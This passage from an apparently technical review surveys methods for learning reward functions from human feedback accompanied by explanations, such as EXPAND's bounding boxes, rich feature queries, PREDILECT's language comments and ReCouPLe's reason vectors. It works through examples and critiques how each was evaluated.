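In *ACTER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2024) again used highway driving. Their program takes a failure, such as a crash, and searches for a small change to the preceding actions that would have prevented it. They ran a user study to test whether these suggestions help people diagnose and correct failures. Here too, people receive explanations rather than adding them to their feedback.

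### Boxes around what matters

Guan, Verma and colleagues (2020) compared feedback with and without explanations in *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, EXPAND, was the forerunner of ITERS.

In EXPAND, a person watches a recording of an agent playing a video game and labels its actions good or bad. The person also draws boxes around the objects that justify each label. In a driving task, for example, they might draw a box around a stop sign to show why braking was right.

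The program then makes five copies of the image, each with a different blur outside the boxes, and gives them all the original label. Twelve copies worked only slightly better than five. Guan and colleagues chose blurring because it hides detail without adding anything new, whereas a black patch could look like a real object in some games.

For an image x, let M be 1 inside the boxes and 0 elsewhere, and let G(x) be the blurred image. Each pixel of the copy is then

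x′ = M × x + (1 − M) × G(x)

The printed formula has M and 1 − M swapped, which would blur the boxed objects. The paper's text and taxi example make clear that the surroundings should be blurred instead.

The agent is again a deep Q-network, which usually picks the action with the highest estimated future reward, Q(s, a). EXPAND adds two *losses*, quantities that training is designed to reduce.

The *advantage loss* compares the labeled action with the action the agent currently rates highest. For example, the agent might estimate 0.70 for accelerating, 0.60 for braking and 0.50 for steering left.

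- If the person labels braking good, the loss is the distance to the favorite, 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10. Training reduces it until braking has the highest estimate.
- If the person labels accelerating bad, the loss is 0.70 − (0.60 − 0.05) = 0.15. The target for a bad action is 0.05 below the best alternative.
- If the person labels steering left bad, the loss is zero, because the agent already prefers something else.

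The program calculates this loss for the original image and for the blurred copies.

The *invariance loss* is the average difference between the estimates for the original and those for its copies:

L = average of |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)| over all copies s′ and actions a

If blurring the roadside scenery lowers the estimate for braking from 0.60 to 0.40, the difference of 0.20 enters the average. Training then pushes the network to ignore the scenery. This loss uses the boxes but not the good-or-bad label.

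The invariance loss has a weight of 0.1, and the advantage loss has a weight of 1. The agent also keeps learning from the game's own reward.

EXPAND blurs the surroundings for both good and bad labels, so the blur gives no clue to the label. ITERS randomizes traffic only in copies of marked stretches, so the randomized traffic can itself be a clue that a stretch was marked. ITERS could reduce this problem by also randomizing the traffic around acceptable lane sequences and giving those copies a count of zero.

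### What the boxes added

Guan and colleagues used five tasks: a simple taxi game and the Atari games Pong, Asterix, Enduro and Montezuma's Revenge. In Enduro, a car-racing game, the agent had 1,000 steps to overtake as many cars as possible. In Montezuma's Revenge, it only had to solve the first room.

In the main tests, a program gave the feedback. Previously trained agents supplied the good and bad labels, and handwritten code drew the boxes, for instance around the ball and both paddles in Pong. The program gave feedback on one trajectory after every fourth episode. The researchers averaged the results over five runs.

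The most informative comparison is between EXPAND and DQN-Feedback, which uses the same agent and advantage loss but no boxes. EXPAND did much better in four of the five tasks and about equally well in the fifth, Montezuma's Revenge. In the taxi game and Pong, EXPAND reached near-optimal play with 35 percent less experience than the methods that learn from labels alone.

In Enduro, EXPAND needed 80,000 samples to score consistently above 60, while an existing method called DQN-TAMER needed 120,000. DQN-TAMER also learns from good and bad labels, but in a different way, so the boxes may not account for the whole difference.

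Guan and colleagues report needing over 30 percent fewer human signals. They infer this from the amount of play, because feedback arrives at fixed intervals and an agent that learns in fewer episodes receives fewer labels. A label with boxes counts as one signal, just like a label alone, so people make fewer judgments but do not necessarily spend less time on them.

The improvement came from keeping the right objects sharp, not from the extra copies alone. When the researchers blurred the whole image or cropped it at random, the agent did no better than with plain labels, and in some tasks it did worse. The ITERS experiments had no similar control, so they don't show whether the same holds for marks on longer stretches of behavior.

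The boxes were also much less useful to other learning methods. One method trained a second network to predict the boxes and hid everything outside them, which improved on DQN-Feedback only in Pong. Another trained the agent's internal attention to match the boxes and failed to learn a usable policy in any task. Guan and colleagues suggest that matching the boxes may have conflicted with seeking reward. In EXPAND, using the blurred copies in only one of the two losses still beat DQN-Feedback, but using them in both worked best.

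### Half an hour with a human trainer

Guan and colleagues also tested EXPAND with three graduate students, who trained agents to play Enduro. The students gave feedback every ten episodes, for around five minutes each time and at most 30 minutes in total. The researchers ran each method three times.

In that time, the trainers gave an average of 2,405 labels without boxes, or 2,026 with boxes. The boxes reduced the number of labels by about 16 percent, but EXPAND still clearly outperformed DQN-Feedback. This is better evidence of saved human effort than the simulated tests, because both groups had the same amount of time.

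The software drew boxes around the lanes and cars and followed them from frame to frame, so the trainers mainly had to remove the irrelevant boxes. It also applied each judgment to every frame shown between 0.2 and 2 seconds earlier. The totals come to more than one label per second, so they may count frames rather than separate decisions.

The test was narrow because it involved only three graduate students playing one game with easily recognizable objects. Drawing boxes would take longer if the software could not detect the objects, and people cannot use a box to criticize something that happens over time, such as too many lane changes.

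### Faster learning toward the same reward

EXPAND sped up learning from a reward that was already suitable. In the simulated tests, the labels came from agents that had learned to do the same task well, so the feedback agreed with the reward. Guan and colleagues suggest that EXPAND could also handle constraints missing from the reward, but they did not test this.

A conflict between the feedback and the reward would be harder to resolve. Suppose a passenger labels a lane change bad, but the reward favors it because it lets the car go faster. The advantage loss would lower the agent's estimate for the lane change, while ordinary training on the reward would raise it again. The result could depend on the weights of the losses and on how often the passenger gave feedback. ITERS subtracts its penalty from the reward, so ordinary training also pushes the agent away from the behavior the user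 marked, provided the network has learned to recognize it.

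## Asking which feature decided a choice between two trajectories

In both ITERS and EXPAND, a person watches an agent and judges what it does. Basu and colleagues instead show a person two short drives through the same traffic and ask which one is better. They then ask which feature was most responsible for the preference. They call this pair of questions a *rich query*.

The person answers the second question from a list of seven features, which are also the features of the reward:

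- closeness to the center of the lane
- closeness to the edge of the road
- alignment with the direction of the road
- distance to other cars
- speed
- being in the right lane
- not driving in reverse

### Two candidate rewards and one pair of drives

The learner gives each candidate set of weights θ a probability, called its belief, and updates it by Bayes' rule after every answer:

new belief(θ) ∝ old belief(θ) × P(answer | θ, query)

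For the comparison, P is the Bradley-Terry formula. For the feature answer, Basu and colleagues assume that people tend to name the feature whose weighted difference between the two drives is largest:

P(feature k | θ, query) = exp(β_F × w_k × |d_k|) / Σ exp(β_F × w_i × |d_i|)

Here d_i is the difference in feature i between the two drives, w_i is that feature's weight, and the sum runs over all seven features. Feature answers have their own rationality parameter, β_F.

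Suppose the learner is considering two passengers, one who cares mostly about distance to other cars and one who cares mostly about the right lane. Drive A is one unit better than drive B on both features, and the drives are equal on the other five. The table uses β = 1.6 for the comparison and β_F = 2.5 for the feature answer, both from the paper.

| | Distance passenger | Right-lane passenger |
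|---|---|---|
| Weight on distance to other cars | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Weight on the right lane | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Reward of A minus reward of B | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Chooses A | 83% | 83% |
| Names distance | 53% | 12% |
| Names the right lane | 12% | 53% |
| Names each of the other five features | 7% | 7% |

If the learner starts with even odds, the choice of A leaves them even. If the passenger then names distance, the probability of the distance passenger rises to 0.53 / (0.53 + 0.12), or 82 percent. A second such answer raises it to 95 percent.

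The first feature answer provides about 0.2 bits of information, far below the maximum of 2.8, because there are only two candidates to tell apart and the formula makes wrong answers likely. It gives a total probability of 36 percent to features that are identical in the two drives.

A better pair of drives could do the same, as with speed and lane changes earlier. Suppose one drive keeps its distance in the left lane and the other follows closely in the right lane, and they again differ by one unit on each feature. Choosing the first drive raises the probability of the distance passenger to 72 percent at β = 1.6 and to 97 percent at β = 5.65. Whether asking for the reason is more useful than offering a better comparison depends on how reliably people answer each question.

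The learner treats the two answers as independent once the reward is known, so it multiplies their probabilities. A person who mistakenly picks the wrong drive can therefore still give useful information by naming the right feature.

### When the deciding feature has a negative weight

The formula for feature answers assumes that the weights are positive. It takes the absolute value of the difference between the drives but not of the weight, so a feature the person dislikes gets a lower probability than one that is the same in both drives.

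For the passenger in the earlier highway example, lane changes decide the choice between the steady and weaving drives, because they lower the reward by 1.2 while the extra speed raises it by only 0.6. But under the formula with β_F = 2.5, this passenger is 90 times as likely to name speed as lane changes.

A designer can avoid the problem by defining every feature so that more of it is better, as with "not driving in reverse," but this requires knowing in advance whether people prefer more or less of each feature. Basu and colleagues' feature for closeness to the edge of the road doesn't fit this rule, because it is highest at the edge, where few passengers want to be.

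When they estimate β_F from people's answers, they put the weight inside the absolute value as well. With that version, the passenger is about 4.5 times as likely to name lane changes as speed. They also mention an alternative that would consider only features favoring the chosen drive, which would rule out speed because it favors the weaving drive.

### Picking the next pair of drives

To learn from few questions, the program picks the pair of drives with the largest *expected volume removed*. An answer removes a lot of volume if most of the currently plausible rewards made it unlikely. Averaged over the possible answers, the quantity simplifies to

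expected volume removed = 1 − Σ P(a)²

where P(a) is the learner's current probability of answer a. It is highest when the learner considers all answers equally likely.

This rule has a flaw. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) proved that, for comparisons, showing the same trajectory twice maximizes the expected volume removed, although the answer reveals nothing. Rich queries have the same flaw. They have 14 possible combinations of answers, and two identical drives make them all equally likely, so the pair scores 1 − 1/14, or 0.93. The informative pair in the table scores 0.83.

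Near-identical options cause a milder form of the same problem. In an example from Bıyık and colleagues, a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate asks whether 4.9 or 5.1 meters per second is better. The question splits the range of speeds in half, but few people could answer it.

One paper recommends choosing questions by *information gain*, which is the learner's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty the person would have when giving it. A question that compares two identical trajectories scores zero. In the paper's study, 15 people answered questions in two simulated tasks and 12 answered questions about a real robot. Participants found the questions chosen by information gain easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behavior the program learned from those questions.

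Basu and colleagues limited this problem by choosing queries from a fixed pool of 7,000. The pool combined 19 plausible rewards with 40 traffic situations, and every drive in it was the best one under one of those rewards. Identical drives could appear only where two rewards led to the same driving.

### Simulated drivers and ten students

Basu and colleagues first tested the method on simulated users with 20 true rewards, putting up to 40 queries to each. They measured the probability the learner assigned to the true weights and to weights close to them, how well its best guess matched the true weights, and how much true reward the car lost by following that guess.

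Rich queries did significantly better on all four measures when users never made mistakes. They also did better with noisy users, over 100 runs for each true reward. But the researchers based the noisy users' reliability on a pilot study with real people, so reliability on comparisons also differed between the two methods. The noisy test therefore doesn't isolate the value of the feature answers.

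Another, more direct test varied the reliability of simulated users' feature answers from random to perfect, while their comparisons were always perfect. At worst, the learner did about as well as with comparisons alone, and at best, as well as with perfect feature answers. It assumed β_F = 2.5 throughout, which was cautious because the pilot had suggested 3.8.

In the main study, ten undergraduate and graduate students each answered 20 comparison-only queries and 20 rich queries. The program learned one reward from each set. The students then compared the drives that the two rewards produced in ten new traffic situations. They chose the drive from the rich-query reward 74 percent of the time. They also rated it higher on how well it matched what they wanted and expected, how much they would like to ride in the car, and how well it balanced safety and efficiency.

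The students found the extra question useful, rating it 5.8 out of 7, and agreed that they would answer such questions even if it meant more work. But the study gave each method the same number of queries, so the method with the extra question received up to 40 answers and the other received 20. Giving the other method 40 queries, or giving both methods equal time, would better show whether a reason is more useful than another choice.

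### More reliable comparisons

In the pilot study, β for comparisons was surprisingly higher when people also answered feature questions (5.65) than when they didn't (1.6). If the true rewards of two drives differed by 0.5, people would choose the better drive 94 percent of the time with feature questions and 69 percent without them.

Basu and colleagues suggest the queries themselves were easier. To make the feature answer useful, their program favored pairs of drives that differed in only a few features, and such pairs are also easier to compare. But most users believed the feature questions had improved their judgment.

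In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) asked 12 people to compare ways for a robot arm to carry a mug of coffee. They independently varied how the program chose its questions and whether a sentence beforehand named the feature to focus on. Naming the feature made the comparisons easier to answer and improved the learned reward, whichever way the program chose its questions.

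This supports the idea that thinking about features helps people compare trajectories. But the reward may also have improved because the program treated the answers as depending on a single feature when it had named that feature in the question.

### "I don't know" helps until the program plans for it

Basu and colleagues also tested letting people skip the feature question when no feature stands out. Their simulated users skipped it if each of the seven features had a probability between about 8 and 21 percent of being the answer. The learner then used only the comparison.

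In one version, the program also accounted for possible skips when choosing queries. The results below are for a single true reward after 40 queries, averaged over 100 runs.

| | Probability of the true weights | Probability of weights close to them |
|---|---|---|
| Users must name a feature | 0.012 | 0.6 |
| Users may skip | 0.016 | 0.8 |
| Users may skip, and the program plans for it | 0.003 | 0.23 |

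Skipping helped because it removed answers that were mostly noise. But planning for skips made learning much worse, even though the program's model of when users would skip was exactly right. The model affected only which queries the program chose, so those choices must have caused the harm. Basu and colleagues suspect that choosing queries by expected volume removed works badly with this model.

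The flaw that Bıyık and colleagues found doesn't fully explain the result. Planning for skips lowers the score of identical drives, because users would skip the feature question, leaving only two possible answers. Bıyık and colleagues' own experiments show that a program can benefit from planning for uncertain answers. Letting simulated users call two trajectories "about equal", and including this answer in the model, reduced wrong answers and improved learning. Information gain still outperformed volume removal.

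### Whether people know their reasons

A person's answer about which feature decided their choice is only useful if they know why they preferred one drive to the other. Psychologists have long disagreed about whether people know this, and an influential view holds that they mostly invent explanations for their choices afterward.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested whether people can accurately report how they weigh attributes when choosing between homes to rent or between movies. Each option had nine attributes, such as size or kitchen quality for homes. After 100 choices, people reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices.

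The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of movies. About half the people in the home studies had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 without them. People also described their own choices more accurately than did observers who had seen all the same choices.

These results are encouraging for feature questions, but the task was easier in that the attributes were listed for every home. A passenger watching two drives has to notice the differences first. The reports also summarized 100 choices, while the answer to a rich query gives the reason for only one.

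### Preferences about single features

In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) ask people for more than the most important feature. In their main example, a person compares two mushrooms and also says which one has the better color, the better smell and so on. These answers show which direction the person prefers for each feature, so the method can handle features that people dislike.

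The learner trains on both kinds of answer:

loss = (1 − m) × loss on whole mushrooms + m × loss on single features

Both parts use the Bradley-Terry formula, the first on a mushroom's total reward and the second on the reward from one feature at a time. Weighting the two parts equally (m = 0.5) worked best.

Asking which feature decided a choice assumes that people have preferences about features separately from the object. Peng and colleagues give the counterexample of a person who prefers footballs to basketballs but has no opinion about bounciness, color or size. A passenger might like high speed on an empty road but dislike it in traffic, so a question about speed alone would have no single answer.

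The person also describes in words which features mattered. The learner treats the unmentioned features as irrelevant and creates more comparisons by swapping their values between the two options while keeping the person's choice.

Suppose the options are ⟨0, 1⟩ and ⟨10, 2⟩, where the first number is the amount of poison. The person prefers the first option and mentions only poison. The learner adds a comparison in which ⟨0, 2⟩ beats ⟨10, 1⟩. For a linear reward, the two comparisons together require

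−10 × w(poison) ≥ |w(other)|

So poison must have a negative weight, and a difference of 10 in poison must matter at least as much as a difference of 1 in the other feature. The other weight does not have to be zero, but training on only these two comparisons pulls it to zero because that gives the lowest loss.

When a person names one of six features and the options differ in all of them, swapping the values of the other five between the options produces 31 extra comparisons. Giving the unmentioned features any possible value would produce 59,049 pairs from one answer if each feature had three values. Peng and colleagues chose swapping because it makes a weaker assumption, that the unmentioned features were irrelevant to this particular comparison.

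Swapping also avoids some of the random combinations that ITERS creates, because every value comes from a real example. In driving, though, it could still create impossible trajectories, such as one with the speed of the first drive and the positions of the second.

### Mushrooms and flights

In the simulated mushroom task, each mushroom had six features with three possible values each. Peng and colleagues tested six rewards, two that depended on one feature, two that depended on three and two that depended on all six. They measured how much probability the learned reward gave to the best mushroom under the true reward.

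The full method needed fewer examples than learning from comparisons alone, and it learned better than using either single-feature preferences or swapping by itself. Its advantage was largest when only one feature mattered. This fits how swapping works, because there are no features left to swap when a person names all six.

The second task used descriptions of flight preferences written by real people. Each flight had eight features, such as price, airline and number of stops. GPT-4 listed the features mentioned in each description. Across 20 rewards, the full method again beat comparisons alone.

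Thirty-six people each answered 30 mushroom queries, with 12 people using each of three methods. Their answers gave results similar to the simulation's. The group that answered single-feature questions without describing their reasons took longer than the comparison-only group and found the task harder and more frustrating. The group using the full method did not differ significantly from the comparison-only group on any of these measures.

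That result is odd, because the full method asks all the same single-feature questions and also asks for a description. With only 12 people in each group, differences between the people could explain it. The result is weak evidence that descriptions take no extra effort.

Peng and colleagues gave participants a reward function and trained them to calculate each mushroom's score from it. The study therefore shows that people can report the important features of a reward function they have been taught, but it doesn't test whether they can identify the reasons for their own preferences.

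### The collision that goes without saying

An earlier experiment also supports drawing conclusions from what people leave out. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) had people teach a program which colored shapes to collect by sending it messages, a form of feedback the next section covers. One version of the program lowered the weights of features that the teacher didn't mention. It earned 42.8 percent of the highest possible score, compared with 34.7 percent for a version that took messages literally and 44.3 percent for human learners. But it also treated neutral messages such as "pink circles" as praise, so lowering those weights may not account for the whole gain.

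In the shape game and the mushroom task, unlike in driving, the researchers assigned the rewards arbitrarily. None of the rewards were obvious, so a teacher had good reason to mention whatever mattered.

Suppose a passenger sees a steady drive without a collision and a drive in which the car changes lanes four times and hits another car. The passenger prefers the first drive and explains that the car in the second "kept changing lanes." They don't mention the collision because everyone knows collisions are bad. Their true weights are −0.3 for each lane change and −10 for a collision.

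Swapping the unmentioned feature creates a new comparison, in which a steady drive with a collision beats a weaving drive without one. The passenger would strongly disagree, since the first is worth −10 and the second −1.2. From the original choice and the new comparison together, the learner infers that a collision is no worse than four lane changes, when for this passenger it is as bad as 33.

If neither drive had included a collision, swapping their collision values would have changed nothing, because the values would have been the same. The cautious version is safer in this case because the bolder one would have created collisions that the passenger never saw and labeled them unimportant.

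The method of Basu and colleagues would have trouble with the same answer. Even with the weight inside the absolute value, their formula gives this passenger less than a one-in-a-billion chance of naming lane changes instead of the collision. After hearing "lane changes," the learner would nearly rule out the passenger's true weights.

People do leave out important causes. *Plural Causes* (Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas, 2026) gives the example of a forest fire, which people blame on lightning and not on oxygen, though they know the fire needed both. People tend to name the least expected cause when all the causes were necessary, and the most normal one when each would have been enough alone. Either the weaving or the collision would be enough for the passenger to reject the second drive, so if the same pattern holds for preferences, a passenger used to weaving cars may well name the weaving.

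Their experiments also show that people judge a combination of causes as an explanation in its own right. A question that allows only one feature rules out answers like "the lane changes and the crash," which a description can include.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, studied a similar risk with demonstrations. In their example, a robot watches a person walk on pavement and has to infer whether grass is also allowed. If both are allowed, a person who is simply walking might use either surface, but a person who is trying to teach would choose the grass to show that it is allowed.

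A robot starts with even odds that walking on grass is allowed, then sees a person use the pavement. If it assumes the person is just walking normally, it lowers the probability that grass is allowed to one in three. If it assumes the person is teaching it, it concludes that grass is forbidden. That conclusion may be wrong if the person wasn't teaching, just as a learner may be wrong to treat a collision as unimportant because it wasn't mentioned.

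Milli and Dragan proved that a robot that wrongly expects a person to teach does no better than one that fails to recognize a teacher. When the person isn't teaching, the best partner is a literal robot, which doesn't expect teaching, so a robot that does expect it can't do better. A teacher adapts to the literal robot, so the two do at least as well together as a literal robot and a person who isn't teaching.

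They also used demonstrations from 60 people, some of whom were trying to teach. The literal interpretation was slightly more accurate even for the people trying to teach, though the difference was not significant. A model closer to how these teachers behaved did not improve the robot's conclusions.

When a person answers by naming a feature, the learner could check its inference before acting on it. Peng and colleagues already ask which option is better on each feature, so the passenger could say that avoiding the collision is better. That would give the learner evidence that the unmentioned feature matters. The learner could swap only the features about which the person has no preference, but the questions would need to allow that answer. In Peng and colleagues' formulation, one of the options has to be better on each feature.

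## Giving the reason for a choice in ordinary language

A fixed list of features limits the reasons people can give. Basu and colleagues' seven driving features don't include lane changes, so a passenger who dislikes weaving would have had to name something else. In ordinary language, the passenger could write "it kept changing lanes" even if no one had anticipated that complaint. This comment also rules out a dislike of speed, which could have been the reason if the passenger had only chosen the steady drive.

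People who can say anything often don't say which feature matters to them. In the shape-collecting game of Sumers and colleagues, 104 teachers wrote whatever they liked after each round. They praised or criticized what the learner had just done in 63 percent of rounds ("Not a good move") and described a feature in only 34 percent ("I think Yellow is bad"). They described features mostly at the start and turned to praise as the learner improved. Praise is as ambiguous as a mark, since it could refer to anything in the round. More recent methods therefore ask people directly why they made a choice.

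### From a comment to a moment in the trajectory

In *PREDILECT*, Holk, Marta and Leite (2024) had people compare two short videos of a robot and optionally type why they preferred one. Their program, also called PREDILECT, processes each comment in four steps.

1. The language model GPT-4 receives the comment, a short description of the task and a list of features. For a robot moving among people, these were distance to the goal, distance to humans and speed.
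2. For each feature in the comment, GPT-4 reports whether the robot handled it well and whether its value was high or low. "Moved at a slower pace" becomes speed, positive, low.
3. The program measures the feature at every step of the preferred trajectory and picks out the stretch where it is lowest or highest. This stretch is a *highlight*.
4. The reward network trains on the comparison and on the highlights together:

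loss = comparison loss − a × (reward on positive highlights) + b × (reward on negative highlights)

The numbers a and b set the strength of the two added terms. The printed formulas have their signs reversed, which would lower the reward for moments that people praised, but the aim stated in the text is to raise it.

So PREDILECT still needs a list of features. People never see it, but GPT-4 has to fit their comments to it.

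A highlight also shows when the robot behaved well, but not what was good about its behavior. If the robot was slowest beside a wall, the loss raises the reward both for moving slowly and for being beside a wall. ITERS and EXPAND avoid this by varying whatever the person did not name.

People may also explain a choice by criticizing the rejected trajectory, but the program searches only the preferred one. Suppose lane changes were on the list and GPT-4 turned "the other car kept changing lanes" into "lane changes, negative, high." The program would find the stretch of the preferred, steadier drive with the most lane changes and lower the reward for that stretch.

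### Forty people and a robot in a corridor

Holk and colleagues first used two simulated tasks, a running figure called Cheetah and a robot arm that reaches for a target. A program supplied the comparisons, 10 percent of which were wrong. It also named features directly, so these tests involved no language. The agents learned faster from 200 comparisons with highlights than from 400 comparisons alone.

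Highlights could not replace the comparisons. In the Cheetah task, the agent earned a reward of 2,378 with both, 635 with highlights alone, and 968 with highlights alone and twice as many queries. The feature used in the explanations was forward speed, which makes up most of Cheetah's standard reward, so the explanations came close to revealing the reward itself.

Holk and colleagues' user study is more informative. They recruited 43 people online and kept 20 in each of two groups. Everyone compared 20 pairs of videos of a robot that had to reach a star without disturbing three people in a corridor. One group could also explain its choices. The robot trained on that group's answers reached a reward just above 0.8, while the other robot settled around 0.6. As in Basu and colleagues' study, both groups made the same number of comparisons, so the reasons were additional feedback.

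When participants had a preference, they explained it 61 percent of the time. Holk and colleagues checked GPT-4's readings of these explanations against those of a human labeler. GPT-4 identified the right feature in 86 percent of cases, the right sentiment in 77 percent and the right magnitude in 80 percent. About 12 percent of the features it reported were not in the comment. Many of its errors matched the task description in the prompt, which suggests GPT-4 was filling in what a sensible person would want. That may be harmless when the person wants what most people want, but it defeats the purpose of asking someone whose wishes are unusual.

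Speed caused the most errors. Two participants explained that they liked a robot because it "moved at a slower pace", but GPT-4 reported low speed as good for one and high speed as bad for the other. The first interpretation rewards the slowest part of the preferred video, while the second penalizes its fastest part, even if the robot never moved fast enough to bother anyone.

### A reason as a direction

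ReCouPLe, the method of Hwang and colleagues, needs no list of features. A language model, which stays fixed throughout, turns the description of the task into a vector g and the person's reason into a vector e. A vector is a list of numbers that gives a position or direction in space. A second network, the encoder, turns each trajectory into a vector v of the same length, and only this network learns. The reward is the product

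R = v · g

which means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results.

ReCouPLe splits the trajectory's vector into a part along the reason and a part at right angles to it:

v_along = (v · e / |e|²) × e

v_rest = v − v_along

The reward splits the same way, into R_along = v_along · g and R_rest = v_rest · g. Training then adjusts the encoder to make R_along account for the preference.

In a two-dimensional example, the reason "the cube is larger" points along the first dimension, so e = (1, 0), and the task vector is g = (1, 1). A person prefers a trajectory in which the robot picks up a large red cube to one in which it picks up a small blue cube. The table shows two encoders that fit this choice equally well. The first encoder represents the difference between the cubes in the second dimension, which stands for color in this example.

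| | Color encoder | Size encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Vector for the large red cube | (1, 3) | (3, 1) |
| Vector for the small blue cube | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Total rewards | 4 and 2 | 4 and 2 |
| R_along | 1 and 1 | 3 and 1 |
| R_rest | 3 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Probability of the person's choice, from the total reward | 88% | 88% |
| Probability of the person's choice, from R_along | 50% | 88% |

An ordinary comparison loss is the same for these encoders. ReCouPLe's *reason loss* applies the Bradley-Terry formula only to R_along, so it is lower for the size encoder. A second term restricts R_rest and has two variants.

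The *equality* variant penalizes the squared difference in R_rest between the two trajectories, which is 4 for the color encoder and 0 for the size encoder. The *inequality* variant only encourages the difference in R_along to exceed the difference in R_rest, and adds the ordinary comparison loss. If an encoder placed the cubes at (3, 2) and (1, 1), they would differ by 2 in R_along and by 1 in R_rest. The penalty would be 1 under the equality variant, while the encoding would be mostly right under the inequality variant. The inequality variant suits comparisons in which the trajectories also differ in ways the person did not mention.

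Finally, a *ratio* term stops the encoder from putting the whole reward into R_along, which would discard other information about the task. The term applies a penalty when R_along's share of the total size of the two parts exceeds a set limit. For the large red cube under the size encoder, that share is 3/4, so a limit of 0.6 would give a penalty of 0.15.

### What ties the direction to size

The labels in the table may not describe what the encoder learns. The encoder starts without any link between words and trajectories, so it could place red cubes far along the first dimension and associate that direction with "larger". If every large cube in training is red, this encoder has the same loss as one that measures size.

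A second task can help distinguish size from color as the basis for a choice. In the experiments, the larger cube was always red when the robot had to pick up a cube and always blue when it had to place one in a bin. Both tasks used the same sentence as the reason, so the preferred cube had to lie further along the same direction whether it was red or blue. Size can meet this requirement in both tasks, but a single rule about color can't. The published tests of ReCouPLe all use at least two tasks, so they don't show that a reason would help if the larger cube were the same color in every task.

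Every comparison of cubes came with the same reason, "the cube is larger", so another fixed sentence might have provided the shared direction just as well. Replacing the reason with an irrelevant sentence would test this, but the reported ablations (tests that remove one part of a method at a time) only remove terms from the loss.

### Swapping the colors

Hwang and colleagues trained on 1,000 comparisons per task, then swapped the colors and measured how often the learned reward ranked the larger cube's trajectory higher. The table's simpler method of using reasons, adapted from Peng and colleagues, keeps the ordinary comparison loss and adds a second loss for how well each trajectory matches the reason.

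| | Pick (two tasks) | Place (two tasks) | Pick (four tasks) | Pull (four tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons from that task alone | 0.540 | 0.830 | 0.540 | 0.867 |
| Comparisons from all tasks | 0.600 | 0.820 | 0.707 | 0.907 |
| Simpler use of reasons | 0.620 | 0.800 | 0.700 | 0.913 |
| ReCouPLe, equality | 0.820 | 0.940 | 0.773 | 0.860 |
| ReCouPLe, inequality | 0.633 | 0.807 | 0.600 | 0.867 |

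With two tasks, the equality variant was clearly best. The multi-task learner without reasons had the same trajectories and a task description that mentioned "the larger cube", but reached only 0.600 on Pick. Without the term that restricts R_rest, ReCouPLe's average over the tasks fell from 0.872 to 0.726, close to the 0.71 from learning on comparisons from both tasks.

With four tasks, the advantage on Pick shrank from 0.22 to less than 0.07, partly because the variety of tasks helped the learner that was given no reasons. On Pull, the equality variant did worse than comparisons from all tasks, and the simpler way of using reasons did best. The inequality variant rarely helped with the cubes, where one reason explained every choice and the trajectories differed in little else.

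On Pick, the equality variant reached an accuracy of 0.733 using 200 comparisons per task with reasons, while 2,000 comparisons without reasons gave 0.693. On Place, however, 2,000 comparisons without reasons did slightly better than 200 with them (0.767 to 0.747). When only a quarter of the comparisons had a reason, accuracy on Pick was still 0.783.

The learner relied more on the color shortcut when it worked from camera images. Trained from images on only Pick comparisons, it scored 0.167, so it favored the wrong cube five times out of six. The equality variant scored 0.707 with two tasks and 0.960 with four.

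Hwang and colleagues also tried more varied reasons. Sixteen paraphrases, including "smaller cube is not picked", raised the equality variant's accuracy on Pick from 0.820 to 0.867. In another test, they trained the learner on three tasks in which a robot arm moves a puck, with reasons such as "lifts puck cleanly", and tested it on a fourth, unseen task. The equality variant scored 0.663 and the inequality variant 0.627, compared with 0.547 for training on comparisons alone. This test is better evidence that the meaning of the sentences matters, because different comparisons had different reasons.

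The inequality variant did best when the researchers tied the background color to the preferred trajectories and then swapped it. It scored 0.793 and 0.900 on two tasks, while ordinary single-task learners scored 0.233 and 0.113.

A program generated all of these reasons. For the cubes, it gave the correct reason for every comparison. For the puck tasks, it calculated how much each part of the true reward favored the preferred trajectory and usually cited one of the parts that favored it most. People may give vaguer or incorrect reasons.

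### Reasons from people, and a simpler remedy

In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) used 350 comparisons with reasons from human annotators. The task was to steer a simulated off-road robot around obstacles. The annotators chose their reasons from a fixed list that included "safe clearance" and "smoothness", so the study tests the value of reasons but not the value of letting people state them in their own words. The reward network had a second output that learned to predict the chosen reasons.

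The researchers also tried *regularization*, which uses no reasons but adds an extra loss that keeps the learned rewards small and stops them from jumping between steps. Three judges then compared the robots' paths without knowing which method had produced them. The table shows how often they preferred each method's paths, for two weights on the learned reward.

| Reward learned from | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.2 |
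|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 33.1% | 23.1% |
| Comparisons and reasons | 65.4% | 66.6% |
| Comparisons and regularization | 68.3% | 81.8% |
| All three | 67.2% | 80.0% |

Reasons helped a great deal without regularization but did not improve the judges' ratings when it was used, although the robot kept furthest from obstacles with both. In this task, much of the apparent benefit of reasons may have come from correcting an erratic reward, which regularization, a generic technique, did at least as well. However, a learner could not find out from regularization whether size or color mattered, and the study had no test in which a misleading feature changed.

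### Telling the learner what to ignore

Language can also clarify demonstrations. In *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025), a person guides a robot arm to show it how to hand over a mug of coffee, and adds an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". The state is 19 numbers that describe the position and rotation of the robot's hand and the positions of the person, laptop and table.

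GPT-4o reads the instruction and a description of the state, then produces a *mask*, which marks each of the 19 numbers as relevant or irrelevant. For the laptop instruction, it should keep only the positions of the hand and the laptop. During training, the program adds random noise to one irrelevant number at a time and penalizes any change in the reward:

masking loss = sum of |R(state with number j changed) − R(state)| over all irrelevant numbers j

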